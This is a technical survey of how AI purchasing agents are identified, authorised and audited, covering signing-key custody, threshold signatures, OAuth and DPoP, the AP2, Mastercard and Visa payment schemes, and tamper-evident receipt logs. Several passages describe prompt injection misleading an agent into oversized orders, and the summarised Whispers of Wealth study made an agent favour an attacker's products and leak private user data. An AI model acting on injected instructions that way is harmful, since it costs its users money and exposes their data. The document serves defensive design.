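- the session and what had happened in it so far
- the person, service account, agent and permissions involved
- the decision, the policy rule behind it, and any human approval
- the result, or the error if the action failed

The system signs with its own key, which the agent doesn't hold. It must check identities against trusted sources rather than accept a typed name as proof, and deny or flag any action if it can't verify the identity behind it.

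Errico treats the model, the agent framework, its memory and all tool outputs as untrusted. The AARM system, its keys, its policies and the machines it runs on are trusted. The answer to the custody question therefore depends on who controls the system, and Errico describes four places to put it:

- **A gateway on the network.** Whoever controls the network between the agent and its tools controls the gateway. The agent can't avoid it if all traffic has to pass through, but it doesn't see tools that use other routes.
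- **A library inside the agent's program.** The agent's developer controls it. It can see the user's original request and the model's reasoning, but other code in the same program may bypass it. If it also holds the signing key, the agent can probably read the key.
- **A monitor in the operating system's kernel.** Whoever administers the machine controls it. It is the hardest to bypass, but it sees only low-level operations such as writing to a connection, so it can't distinguish an order from a catalogue request. Errico says that it can't meet the specification alone.
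- **A hook in a vendor's service.** This is for agents such as ChatGPT, which run on the vendor's machines. The customer writes the policy, but has to trust the vendor to consult it before every action.

A gateway can still sign the agent's own account of events, because it sees the user's original request only if another component passes it along. If that component is the agent framework, one field in the signed receipt comes from an untrusted source. Harbour Books could avoid this by having the manager's software send the request directly to the gateway.

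Errico's specification includes a test for each requirement but no experiments. In one test, implementers set a rule that forbids an action, submit the action, and confirm that it is not carried out and that a denial receipt appears. None of the tests checks whether an operator could sign a receipt for an action that never happened, because Errico assumes that the signer and its keys are trustworthy.

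### Verifiability-First Agents

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, describes a similar design and reports experimental results. A wrapper around the agent's tools intercepts each call, hashes the input, forwards the call, and hashes the result. It passes these to a separate service, the Verifier Stack, which signs them with its own RSA key. The receipt has this form:

R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

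Here id is a unique number for the action, t is the time, and σ is the Verifier Stack's signature. Small monitoring programs, called audit agents, compare the receipts with a file of rules about what the agent may do. If they find a likely violation, the system can demand an explanation from the agent, block its tools or pause it.

No field in the receipt names the agent or its owner. The receipt therefore can't contain a false name, but an investigator would need other records to find out which agent made the call. The Verifier Stack signs the receipts, so they show that the Verifier Stack recorded an action. Gupta's claim that they prevent an agent from denying what it did goes further than this. In Gupta's implementation, the Verifier Stack ran as a local service, so an administrator of the machine may have been able to use its key.

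Gupta ran 150 test episodes using agents built on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The agents could search, run code and edit files. The full design was compared with a system that had no verifier and one that monitored ordinary logs:

| System | Seconds to detect a violation | Seconds to stop it | Attribution confidence | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 35.4 | 18.9 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
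| Log monitoring | 21.8 | 11.3 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Full design | 11.9 | 9.2 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

Removing the signed receipts from the full design made it take 13.4 seconds longer to detect violations and lowered its attribution confidence by 0.21. Gupta puts the slowdown from all the checking at under 6.5 percent.

These results are weak evidence because the paper's text and tables disagree. Gupta writes that detection was 12.4 percent faster than with log monitoring, but a fall from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds is 45 percent. Stopping a violation takes about six seconds according to the text but 9.2 in the table, and the false alarm rate is under 7 percent in the text but 9 percent in the table. Gupta also defines attribution confidence as the share of episodes that an investigator could reconstruct perfectly from signed receipts, yet the system without a verifier scores 0.62 with no signed receipts.

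Even if the table is right, it only measures how well the design catches a misbehaving agent. Gupta reports no test with a stolen Verifier Stack key or an operator who signs false receipts.

### Splitting a key among three parties

Threshold signing prevents any one party from signing alone. For example, Harbour Books could divide its agent's key among its accounts office, the hosting company that runs the agent and an outside custodian, so that any two of them can sign together.

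The shares can be points on a straight line. If the private key is 42 and the randomly chosen slope is 17, the line is f(x) = 42 + 17x, with all arithmetic modulo 101 (Ed25519 uses a 253-bit prime instead). The hosting company gets f(1) = 59, the accounts office f(2) = 76 and the custodian f(3) = 93. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, f(0). For example, the first two give 2·59 − 76 = 42. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line runs through it for every possible key.

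If two parties pooled their shares to sign, whoever did the calculation would learn the key. They can avoid this with Ed25519 and related schemes, because the main part of a signature is z = r + c·s. Here s is the private key, r is a number that must be unpredictable and never used twice, and c is a hash that covers the message. The two parties can each compute part of z:

1. The hosting company picks the random number 20 and the accounts office picks 33. They exchange public values derived from these numbers, and both compute c. Say that c = 7.
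2. The hosting company computes 20 + 7·2·59 = 846, which is 38 modulo 101.
3. The accounts office computes 33 − 7·76 = −499, which is 6 modulo 101.
4. Somebody adds the two parts and gets z = 44.

A single keyholder with r = 20 + 33 = 53 would get the same result, since 53 + 7·42 = 347, which is 44 modulo 101. Nobody has put the key back together, and Lyle Press checks the signature in the usual way.

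In FROST, a threshold scheme specified by the Internet Research Task Force, each signer holds a share of the private key, and a minimum number of signers, the threshold, must take part to produce a signature. Each signer uses two random numbers per signature instead of one, to block attacks that combine several signing sessions. FROST is secure as long as the signers received their shares safely and an attacker controls fewer of them than the threshold. A party that creates the key and hands out the shares has seen the whole key, so the signers may prefer to generate it jointly. NIST is still collecting threshold schemes for evaluation, and scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026.

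A second signer helps against prompt injection only if it examines the order. The FROST specification recommends that signers check each message so that they don't act as "signing oracles", which sign whatever anyone submits. If the accounts office's software automatically signed everything from the hosting company, a misled agent could still order 400 copies.

The signers also have to be independent. Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of breaking into each of the three in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that the attacker gets into at least two is 3·0.01²·0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. If all three signers run on one cloud account, breaking into that account gives the attacker every share, and the chance goes back to about 1 percent. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes this kind of correlated failure as the most dangerous, especially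 when it affects the agent, the policy check and the signer together.

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required at least three people to approve a transfer. According to NCC Group's *In depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*, the thieves put malicious code into the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, the service Bybit used for approvals. The signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but they were approving a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the signers used the same compromised interface. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they also approved the change without checking its full details on their hardware device. The thieves didn't need to steal a key or get around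 the three-signer rule. Signers who all relied on an agent's summary of an order would be open to the same attack, so each signer needs to read the original order with separate software.

A threshold signature also doesn't show Lyle Press who took part, or even that more than one party did. To find out, Lyle Press can ask for separate signatures under separate keys. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a rule requiring two such signatures. The software rejected all 1,000 records with one genuine and one forged signature, and all 1,000 in which one key signed twice. These results confirm that the software counts keys correctly, but it can't detect one person holding two registered keys, which is Douceur's problem of multiple identities again.

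### When the operator signs as the agent

Taking the key away from the agent usually gives somebody else the power to sign in its name. Suppose the manager of Harbour Books orders 400 copies of a book by sending a request directly to the signer that holds the key. The book doesn't sell, so the manager blames a prompt injection and produces a signed record that names the agent. If the manager could make the signer name the agent, the record doesn't show which of them placed the order.

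*HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording how authority passes from a person through a chain of agents, acknowledges the problem. In version 0.1, the issuer signs every step with its own key, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded the step but not that a particular agent took it. The next version is supposed to give each agent its own key, but this will help only if the operator can't also use that key. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company that signs a record of its own agents' actions doesn't prove that the actions happened, but it does commit itself to the record's accuracy.

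That commitment may be all Lyle Press needs to get paid, since Harbour Books owes the money whether the manager or the agent placed the order. The difference matters more to the hosting company, an insurer, or the developer of the model, any of whom might have to pay for an agent's mistake. It also matters to researchers who use such records to study how agents behave, because they would count the manager's decisions as the agent's if they couldn't tell them apart.

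Harbour Books can make false attribution harder by sealing the agent's key to measured software, or by giving a share of the key to a signer it doesn't control that checks where each request came from. A receipt signed by Lyle Press would confirm that the order arrived, but not who wrote it. Even if these measures work, the manager can still tell the agent to order 400 copies. The agent would then have made the request itself, and only a trustworthy record of its instructions would show whose idea it was.

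## Proving on whose behalf the agent acts

An agent can have a well-guarded key and an accurate certificate but no authority to buy books for anyone. Suppose the certificate names the hosting company that runs the purchasing agent, and the order reads "I act for Harbour Books". Lyle Press then knows who signed the order, but only the agent's own statement supports the claim that it acts for Harbour Books. Since Harbour Books would be invoiced on the basis of that claim, the evidence for it has to come from Harbour Books.

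### Quoting and delegation

The "speaks for" logic of Lampson and colleagues distinguishes between quoting somebody and acting on their behalf. Let K be the agent's public key and m the order. The agent's signature gives Lyle Press this line:

K says (Harbour says m)

Lampson and colleagues also write this as (K|Harbour) says m, where K|Harbour is a principal called "K quoting Harbour". The general rule is P2, in which ≡ means that two statements are equivalent:

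(A|B) says s ≡ A says (B says s)

All Lyle Press learns is that K attributes the order to Harbour, and the impostor can produce (K′|Harbour) says m whenever it likes.

For real authority they introduce the principal "B for A", meaning B acting on behalf of A. Its main axiom is D1:

(A ∧ (B|A)) ⇒ (B for A)

In words, "B for A" says whatever A says and B also says while quoting A. To set up a delegation, both parties make the same statement, here called d:

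d: (K|Harbour) ⇒ (K for Harbour)

The derivation then takes five lines:

1. Harbour says d. Lyle Press needs a signature from a key that it already accepts as Harbour Books'.
2. (K|Harbour) says d. The agent signs this to accept the delegation.
3. (Harbour ∧ (K|Harbour)) says d, because both of them said it.
4. d, by D1 and the handoff rule.
5. (K for Harbour) says m, once the agent signs an order that quotes Harbour.

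The impostor can sign line 2 for its own key, but it can't supply line 1, and D1 requires both.

The conclusion is "K for Harbour says m", not "Harbour says m", so it still identifies the agent. Lyle Press can therefore accept book orders from "K for Harbour" but accept a change of bank details only from Harbour itself. The agent also has to quote Harbour each time it acts for Harbour. If the hosting company's agent buys for both Harbour Books and Marlow Books, an order that quotes Marlow can't end up on Harbour's account by accident.

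Lampson and colleagues suggested that a delegation last perhaps 30 minutes, after which B has to ask A to renew it. This suits a person at a workstation but not an agent that shops until Friday while the buyer is away. For jobs that outlast the user's session, they proposed a service that would renew the delegation for the user, but they hadn't worked out the details. The payment schemes described below instead use longer delegations with narrow limits.

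### A chain of three signatures

Suppose Harbour Books' buyer has the public key K₁, and Lyle Press has a certificate showing that K₁ belongs to someone entitled to buy for the shop. The agent's key is K₂. The agent hands the job to a sub-agent, a second program with the key K₃. Lyle Press receives three signed documents:

- **The buyer's authority**, signed with the private key for K₁. It lets K₂ order from Lyle Press for Harbour Books, up to 500 euros in total, until Friday at 18:00, and lets K₂ pass on part of this authority.
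- **The agent's authority**, signed with the private key for K₂. It lets K₃ order from Lyle Press up to 480 euros, until the same time, without passing anything on. It contains a hash of the buyer's authority.
- **The order**, signed with the private key for K₃. It asks Lyle Press for 40 copies at 12 euros, 480 euros in all, and contains a hash of the agent's authority.

| Document | Key Lyle Press uses to verify it | What else Lyle Press checks |
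|---|---|---|
| Buyer's authority | K₁, from the certificate | It names Lyle Press as supplier and hasn't expired |
| Agent's authority | K₂, as named in the buyer's authority | The buyer allowed K₂ to pass authority on. The hash matches. The limit, supplier and expiry are no wider than the buyer's |
| Order | K₃, as named in the agent's authority | The hash matches. The total is within 480 euros. The order is new and addressed to Lyle Press |

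If everything passes, the order comes from "K₃ for (K₂ for the buyer)", and this compound name records everyone involved.

If the sub-agent tries to enlarge the order by changing the limit in the agent's authority from 480 to 4,800 euros, K₂'s signature no longer verifies. An attacker could instead use prompt injection to get the agent to sign an authority for 4,800 euros. That signature is valid, but the limit exceeds the buyer's 500 euros, so Lyle Press rejects the authority. A seller that checked the order only against the agent's 4,800-euro limit would ship 400 copies.

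Substituting a key also fails, because each document names the key used to verify the next. If the impostor replaces K₃ with K′ in the agent's authority, the authority's signature no longer verifies. The impostor can write a new authority naming K′ and sign it with K′, but Lyle Press will check it with K₂, the key named in the buyer's authority. It can also copy both genuine authorities and attach its own order, but the order must verify under K₃.

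The hashes prevent splicing. If the buyer had given the agent a separate authority for Christmas stock, nobody could attach the sub-agent's document to that authority and charge the order to the wrong budget.

Signatures alone can't enforce a limit on total spending. The sub-agent can sign two different orders for 480 euros, and each passes every check in the table, even though they total 960 euros. The agent can also authorize two sub-agents to spend 480 euros each. Lyle Press therefore has to keep a running total of orders placed under the buyer's authority, whichever sub-agent places them. This works because the buyer named a single supplier. If the authority were valid at any publisher, two publishers could each accept an order for 480 euros without knowing about the other order.

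### OAuth: one server signs the whole chain

Most business software handles delegation through OAuth, in which an authorisation server issues an access token and the program presents it to the service it is calling. The authorisation server could be Lyle Press's own, or one at Harbour Books that Lyle Press has agreed to accept.

The 2020 standard for OAuth token exchange covers programs that act for somebody else. The agent sends the server a subject token, which represents the buyer, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server returns a new token with the buyer in the "sub" field and the agent in the "act" field. If the agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the server can issue another token with the sub-agent in the "act" field as the current actor and the agent nested inside that field as the previous actor.

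This resembles the three-document chain, but only the server signs it. Lyle Press gets no statement from the buyer or the agent that it can check. In the logic's terms, the server is quoting the buyer and the agent, and Lyle Press believes the quotation because it has chosen to rely on the server. A compromised server could therefore invent the entire chain. Under the standard, recipients are to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only.

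The actor token is optional. Without one, the server may issue a token that names only the buyer. The standard calls this impersonation, and Lyle Press then can't tell the agent from the buyer.

A token's permissions are often broad labels such as "orders", which can't express a limit such as 500 euros at one supplier. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards institute, points to two remedies. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request detailed permissions. Transaction Tokens, still in development, are meant to help ensure that authority shrinks as one program passes it to another.

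An ordinary access token is also a bearer token, meaning that anyone who copies it can use it. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a 2023 standard, ties the token to a key:

1. The agent generates a key pair and proves to the authorisation server that it can use the private key.
2. The server puts a thumbprint of the public key into the token.
3. For each request, the agent signs a short proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The public key is in the proof's header.
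4. Lyle Press verifies the proof with that key, and then checks that the key's thumbprint matches the one in the token.

Step 4 uses a key supplied by the sender, as the flawed node-jose library did, but this is safe here because the server's signature on the token covers the thumbprint. A thief who copies only the token can't sign a valid proof.

DPoP doesn't show who owns the key. If an attacker tricks the buyer into approving the attacker's own program, the server will tie the token to the attacker's key. Like a minimal Web Bot Auth signature, the DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request. With token exchange and DPoP together, Lyle Press has the server's statement that the agent may order and proof that someone holding the right key made the request, but it must still trust the agent about what the order contains.

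### Payment mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, lets an order carry the buyer's own signature. It is now being developed further at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for version 0.2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

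AP2's signed authorizations are called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how the agent pays, and the payment processor and the company that supplies the payment credential, such as a digital wallet provider, both check it. Either kind of mandate can be open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't chosen yet, or closed, meaning it approves one particular purchase.

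If Harbour Books' buyer wants the agent to order while the buyer is away, the process goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows 40 copies of one title from Lyle Press, and the payment mandate allows up to 500 euros. Both expire on Friday and contain the agent's public key.
2. A trusted surface shows the drafts to the buyer. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model. The buyer approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
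3. The agent fills a basket at Lyle Press, which signs the contents and price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. They include a hash of the basket that Lyle Press signed and a hash of the matching open mandate.
5. The wallet checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token. Lyle Press checks the checkout mandates against the basket and the buyer's limits.

A verifier must reject any limit it doesn't understand, so if Lyle Press's software didn't recognize a rule in the mandate, it would have to refuse the order or ask for the buyer. The process is simpler when the buyer is present, because the buyer approves the final basket and the agent only delivers the signed result. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how a related shopping protocol carries these documents, requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's signed terms, so the signature from the buyer's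 side also covers the shop's signature.

The strength of the evidence depends on whose key signs in step 2, and AP2 allows two models. With a user credential, the buyer signs the mandate with a key from an issuer independent of the agent. With a trusted agent provider, the company behind the agent signs after getting the buyer's consent on its own screen, so Lyle Press has only that company's word that the buyer agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep this signing key away from the agent, but Lyle Press can't check whether it does. The full sample mandates in the documentation carry a key label that begins "agent-provider-key". A merchant that wants the buyer's own signature should check which model a mandate uses.

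The agent also writes the first draft, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants. The buyer's review is meant to catch mistakes, but a draft can mislead the buyer. Each permitted item has an identifier and a title, but the matching rule compares only identifiers. If the agent paired the right title with another book's identifier, the buyer would approve the title and Lyle Press would ship the other book. The trusted surface could prevent this by looking up the identifier in Lyle Press's catalogue before displaying the title.

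The division between the two mandates helps with running totals, because the wallet sees payments to every shop and can add up spending that no single publisher could see. AP2 has a budget limit for repeated purchases and requires whoever evaluates the limit to track earlier payments. For a single purchase, AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. An attacker in control of the agent would ignore that rule. AP2 suggests that ordinary code, out of the model's reach, should check each closed mandate before signing it. AP2 allows wallets and processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it. A wallet that wants to protect its customers should reject them anyway. An invoiced order may not involve a wallet, in which case Lyle Press would have to keep the running total itself.

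Version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it has no standard form for passing on the agent's 480-euro authority. The buyer could sign separate mandates for the sub-agent's key. Alternatively, the sub-agent could prepare the order and the agent could sign it, which would hide the sub-agent from Lyle Press.

### Mastercard's and Visa's schemes

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, uses a similar chain with three layers:

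- The credential provider, typically the card issuer, signs a credential containing the key on the buyer's device. It lasts about a year.
- The device key signs the buyer's limits and the agent's public key. This layer lasts from 24 hours to 30 days, so an authority until Friday would normally fit.
- The agent signs the final purchase in two parts, one for the payment network and one for the merchant. These last about five minutes.

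If the buyer confirms the exact purchase, the third layer is unnecessary and the agent only forwards the signed result. In both cases the authority comes from the buyer's device, and the credential provider vouches for the device's key. The chain ends with the agent, and the draft describes no layer for a sub-agent.

Software checks the amount, payee and merchant that the buyer signs, but the signed product name, brand, colour and size are only descriptive and can't be enforced. If the buyer specifies a hardback only in the description, they have to trust the agent to choose that edition. According to a separate draft submitted to the IETF, such limits also don't account for conditions at the time the agent acts. For example, an authorization to restock might still be valid after the shop's storeroom has flooded.

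Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent uses its own key to sign what it intends to do, data for recognising the customer, and optional payment details. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants to verify signed requests much as in Web Bot Auth, and VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants check the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

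Visa therefore vouches for the agent, and the agent vouches for the buyer's wishes. The agent's operator could lose Visa's approval, which makes the agent's claim more credible than the impostor's. But the agent's signature shows only what the agent claims the buyer wants. Confirmation that the buyer wanted the purchase has to come from something else, such as a payment credential whose issuer checked with the buyer. Visa's and Mastercard's schemes could work together, because Visa's identifies the agent and Mastercard's carries the buyer's limits.

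| Scheme | Who signs the buyer's authority | What remains the agent's own word |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange with DPoP | The authorisation server | The contents of the order |
| AP2 with a user credential | The buyer's key | The draft, until the buyer reviews it, and any choice within the limits |
| AP2 with a trusted agent provider | The company behind the agent | The same, while the buyer's consent is the company's word |
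| Verifiable Intent | The key on the buyer's device | Whether the product fits its description, and any choice within the limits |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Nobody, though Visa approves the agent | The buyer's wishes, unless a payment credential or login confirms them |

### Tests of the payment protocols

For *Whispers of Wealth*, a January 2026 paper, Debi and Zhu built a working AP2 shopping agent with Google's development kit and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then attacked it with prompt injection. One attack made the agent favour the attacker's products in its rankings, and the other made it disclose private user data. They report that simple prompts reliably achieved both.

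The tests covered one agent, built on one small model, before version 0.2 came out, so they don't show how often a commercial agent would fail. But neither attack needed a false signature, and nothing in version 0.2 would necessarily stop them. AP2 relies on the buyer's limits to cap the loss from manipulated purchases. This is a good defense against the ranking attack, but it doesn't help with the second attack, because a spending limit doesn't restrict what the agent reveals.

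The card companies' own tests check whether software follows the rules. The sample code for Verifiable Intent includes a script that tries all five types of limit. Mastercard also gives merchants a list of tests to run on their own systems, such as confirming that their software validates the agent's Web Bot Auth signature, links the customer's ID token to the right account, and checks the signature and single-use number on the payment data. These tests can reveal a missing check, but they can't show whether an agent's purchase matches what the buyer wanted.

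### NIST's position in 2026

NIST has not yet issued a standard for agent identity. On 5 February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on next steps scheduled for 10 November.

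In the August post, written after reading those responses, NIST says it wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating it. It considers sharing credentials a bad idea in every context. If the buyer at Harbour Books gave the agent a personal password, Lyle Press couldn't tell the agent's actions from the buyer's, and the agent could do anything the buyer could. NIST also objects to long-lived access keys, because they work for anyone who finds them and usually grant too much access.

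For companies, NIST thinks OAuth and SPIFFE already provide much of what is needed, and it recommends DPoP to protect against many kinds of token theft. It considers consumer agents a harder case, because a business has little or no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance is exploring ways to give agents credentials tied to their users, but NIST describes this work as early.

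NIST also warns against asking people to approve too much. Users who see constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading, so their approval is poor evidence of what they wanted. This is a reason to prefer a mandate that the buyer reads once, with a clear limit and expiry date, to a prompt for every order. A buyer's signature is also weaker evidence of intent when the buyer approves dozens of mandates a day, even if Lyle Press can verify every one.

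## Receipts signed by the service that received the action

A mandate records what Harbour Books allowed its agent to do, but not what the agent did. Suppose a hosting company runs the purchasing agent, and the shop's manager wants to know what the agent ordered that week. The manager is now the verifier. The hosting company's log isn't enough, because the company is one of the parties the manager wants to check.

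A signed receipt for each action is better than an ordinary log, but its value depends on whether the signer is the agent, a gateway run by the agent's operator, or the service that received the call.

| Signer | What the signer can observe | Who can invent or omit a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, or the software running it | The model's request and the tool's reply | Anyone who controls the agent, including the operator |
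| A gateway run by the operator | Calls that pass through it, and its own policy decisions | The operator |
| The receiving service | The request that arrived and the service's own response | The service |

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software running the agent makes each tool call and signs a receipt for it. The language model can't access the key, so it can't produce a receipt for a call that was never made. This works well for catching a model's false statements about its own work, but it doesn't help the manager check the hosting company, which controls the software and the key. The signature is also an HMAC, a shared-secret code like the one in HS256, so anyone who can verify a receipt can also forge one.

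### What "independently verifiable" means

Two drafts submitted to the IETF in August 2026 describe receipts signed by a gateway. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) defines a format called Acta. The gateway, a program between the agent and its tools, checks each call against a policy, then signs the tool's name, the decision, the time and its own identifier. Farley calls the receipts independently verifiable because anyone with the signer's public key can check them offline.

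Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, uses the phrase in the same sense. The check needs only the records and a public key that the verifier obtained elsewhere. Sahu wants people to be able to check an agent's history without trusting whoever supplies it, because operators can silently edit ordinary logs. But in Sahu's design, a control program running beside the agent signs the records, so the operator will usually control the key. Sahu acknowledges that whoever has the key can write a well-formed log of events that never happened.

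Both drafts are right that a signature lets someone check whether a receipt has been altered. If the hosting company gives the manager a signed receipt for 40 copies, the manager can confirm that nobody without the key has changed it. This protects against an intruder in the archive, or an employee who can edit files but can't use the key. But if the agent ordered 400 copies and the hosting company signed a receipt for 40, the check still succeeds. The manager can verify the signature without the hosting company's help, but must still trust the company to have recorded the order accurately.

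Farley applies a stricter test to the evidence that an Acta receipt can list for a decision, such as a fund administrator's confirmation that the agent may use certain data. A recipient may count this as independent corroboration only if the administrator signed it, the recipient got the administrator's key from outside the receipt, and the receipt's signer doesn't control the key's owner. Otherwise the signer could corroborate itself with a second key. The hosting company's receipts would fail the same test if the manager used them as evidence about the hosting company.

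Farley also warns against treating a decision to allow an action as proof that the action happened. An Acta receipt marked "allow" shows that the gateway permitted the order, but the connection may have failed afterward. Proving that the order went through requires a second receipt, issued after the call returns. If the same gateway signs both, the second receipt adds detail but isn't independent evidence.

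### Hash chains and missing receipts

In both drafts, a receipt can include a hash of the one before it, which Sahu requires for every receipt after the first. Sahu computes the hash over the exact bytes of the previous line, including its signature. Suppose the hosting company's log has three receipts: a catalogue request on Tuesday, an order for 40 copies on Wednesday and an order for 400 on Thursday. Whether the manager can detect tampering depends on who does it and where:

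- If an intruder without the key deletes Wednesday's receipt, the hash in Thursday's no longer matches the line before it, and the manager can see that something is missing.
- If somebody deletes Thursday's receipt, the other two still form a valid chain. Nothing in them shows how long the log used to be.
- If the hosting company changes Wednesday's receipt, it can recompute the later hashes and sign everything again from that point.
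- If the gateway never recorded Thursday's order, there is nothing to delete.

Farley considers the second case the most important to guard against, because operators usually most want to hide the latest receipt. The remedy is to keep a signed statement of the number of receipts and the last hash where the signer can't rewrite it. If the manager received this statement every night, the hosting company could no longer shorten or rewrite the log unnoticed.

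The nightly statement doesn't help with the fourth case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that omitting an action changes neither the signed entries nor an outside checkpoint of those entries, so both still verify. It also cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small and gives little evidence of how often real operators tamper with logs, but the proof predicts that the hash chain would miss every omission.

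Designers of such systems often acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to let outsiders verify an agent's history without trusting its operator, but lists completeness as a non-goal. It protects the events that reach the recorder and doesn't guarantee that every event is recorded.

*HANSARD* (2026) places separate recording programs at five points, including calls to the model, calls to tools and messages between agents. Each program keeps its signing key in protected hardware and numbers its entries. If entry 9 follows entry 7, the reader knows that one is missing. But an agent that uses a connection without a recording program leaves no gap in the numbers, so the design depends on having one on every connection.

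For an order sent to Lyle Press, there is already an observer outside the hosting company. Lyle Press itself received the order.

### How Sello works

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service receiving a call signs the receipt. Figuera compares this to Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report the location of a lost tag in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read.

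Harbour Books first creates an encryption key pair. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, and only the holder of the private key can read it. An issuer then signs an access token for the agent. The token contains the shop's public encryption key and may list the public logs where services should send receipts. When the agent orders 40 copies, the following happens:

1. The agent sends Lyle Press the order and the token.
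2. Lyle Press verifies the issuer's signature on the token.
3. It accepts the order, or refuses it under its own rules.
4. It writes a record containing an identifier derived from the token, the type of action, a hash of the order, a hash of its reply, the result and the time.
5. It encrypts the record with the public key in the token.
6. It signs the encrypted record and a readable header with its own private key. The header identifies Lyle Press's key, the log and the token's hash.
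7. It sends the result, called an envelope, to the log, which returns a proof that it has included the entry.

On Friday, the manager's software collects the receipts:

1. It hashes the token and asks each log it trusts for entries with that hash.
2. It checks that each envelope names the log that returned it.
3. It verifies the log's proof of inclusion.
4. It looks up Lyle Press's public key in a registry of services and verifies the signature.
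5. It decrypts the record with the shop's private key and reads it.

The hosting company can't forge a receipt from Lyle Press, because it doesn't have Lyle Press's private key. It also can't redirect the receipts by giving Lyle Press another encryption key, because the issuer's signature covers the encryption key in the token. Figuera found no earlier protocol that puts an encryption key in a token for this purpose. The closest is DPoP, which ties a token to a signing key.

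The record contains hashes of the order and reply, so the manager can't read the quantity from it. If the hosting company supplies a copy of the order, the manager can hash it and compare the result with the record. Otherwise, the manager would have to ask Lyle Press. Sello also lets services add their own fields, and a publisher would do well to include the title, quantity and price.

The scheme depends heavily on the token's issuer, which Figuera leaves out of the list of participants. If the hosting company issues the tokens, it can make a second token containing its own encryption key and use it to place orders. Lyle Press would sign valid receipts for those orders, but the manager wouldn't know which hash to search for and couldn't decrypt the records. Harbour Books should therefore choose an issuer that the hosting company doesn't control, and Lyle Press should accept tokens for the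 shop's account only from that issuer.

Unless Lyle Press also requires DPoP, a thief who copies the token can place orders, and the receipts will contain the same identifier as the receipts for the agent's own orders.

### How a log proves that it includes a receipt

The log arranges its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the same structure that Certificate Transparency uses. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* gives the exact construction. Suppose the log has four entries, r₀ to r₃, and Lyle Press's receipt is r₂. Let H be the hash function and ‖ mean joining two strings. The log first hashes each entry with the byte 00 in front:

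a = H(00 ‖ r₀), b = H(00 ‖ r₁), c = H(00 ‖ r₂), d = H(00 ‖ r₃)

It then hashes these values in pairs with the byte 01 in front, and does the same with the two results:

g = H(01 ‖ a ‖ b), h = H(01 ‖ c ‖ d)

k = H(01 ‖ g ‖ h)

The last value, k, is the root. The log signs it together with the number of entries. To prove that r₂ is in the tree, the log sends the manager only d and g. The manager's software does the rest:

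1. It computes c from the receipt it already has.
2. It computes h from c and d.
3. It computes k from g and h.
4. It compares the result with the signed root.

If r₂ weren't in the tree, the log would have to find two inputs with the same hash to produce a proof that leads from r₂ to k. The different first bytes stop the log from passing off a value inside the tree as an entry. The proof stays short as the log grows because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries and 20 for a log of a million.

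The manager can also check that the log hasn't changed or removed earlier entries. Suppose the manager saved k, and the log has since grown to seven entries. The new root is H(01 ‖ k ‖ l), where l covers the three new entries. The log sends l, and the manager computes the new root from k and l. If the log had altered or removed r₂, its new root would not match the one the manager computed.

A dishonest log could still keep two trees and show one to the manager and the other to everybody else. Farley notes that chained receipts alone can't reveal this. The usual defence is to have several independent organisations, called witnesses, check that each new root extends the previous one and then sign the new root too. In Sello, the manager is expected to use a root that witnesses have signed.

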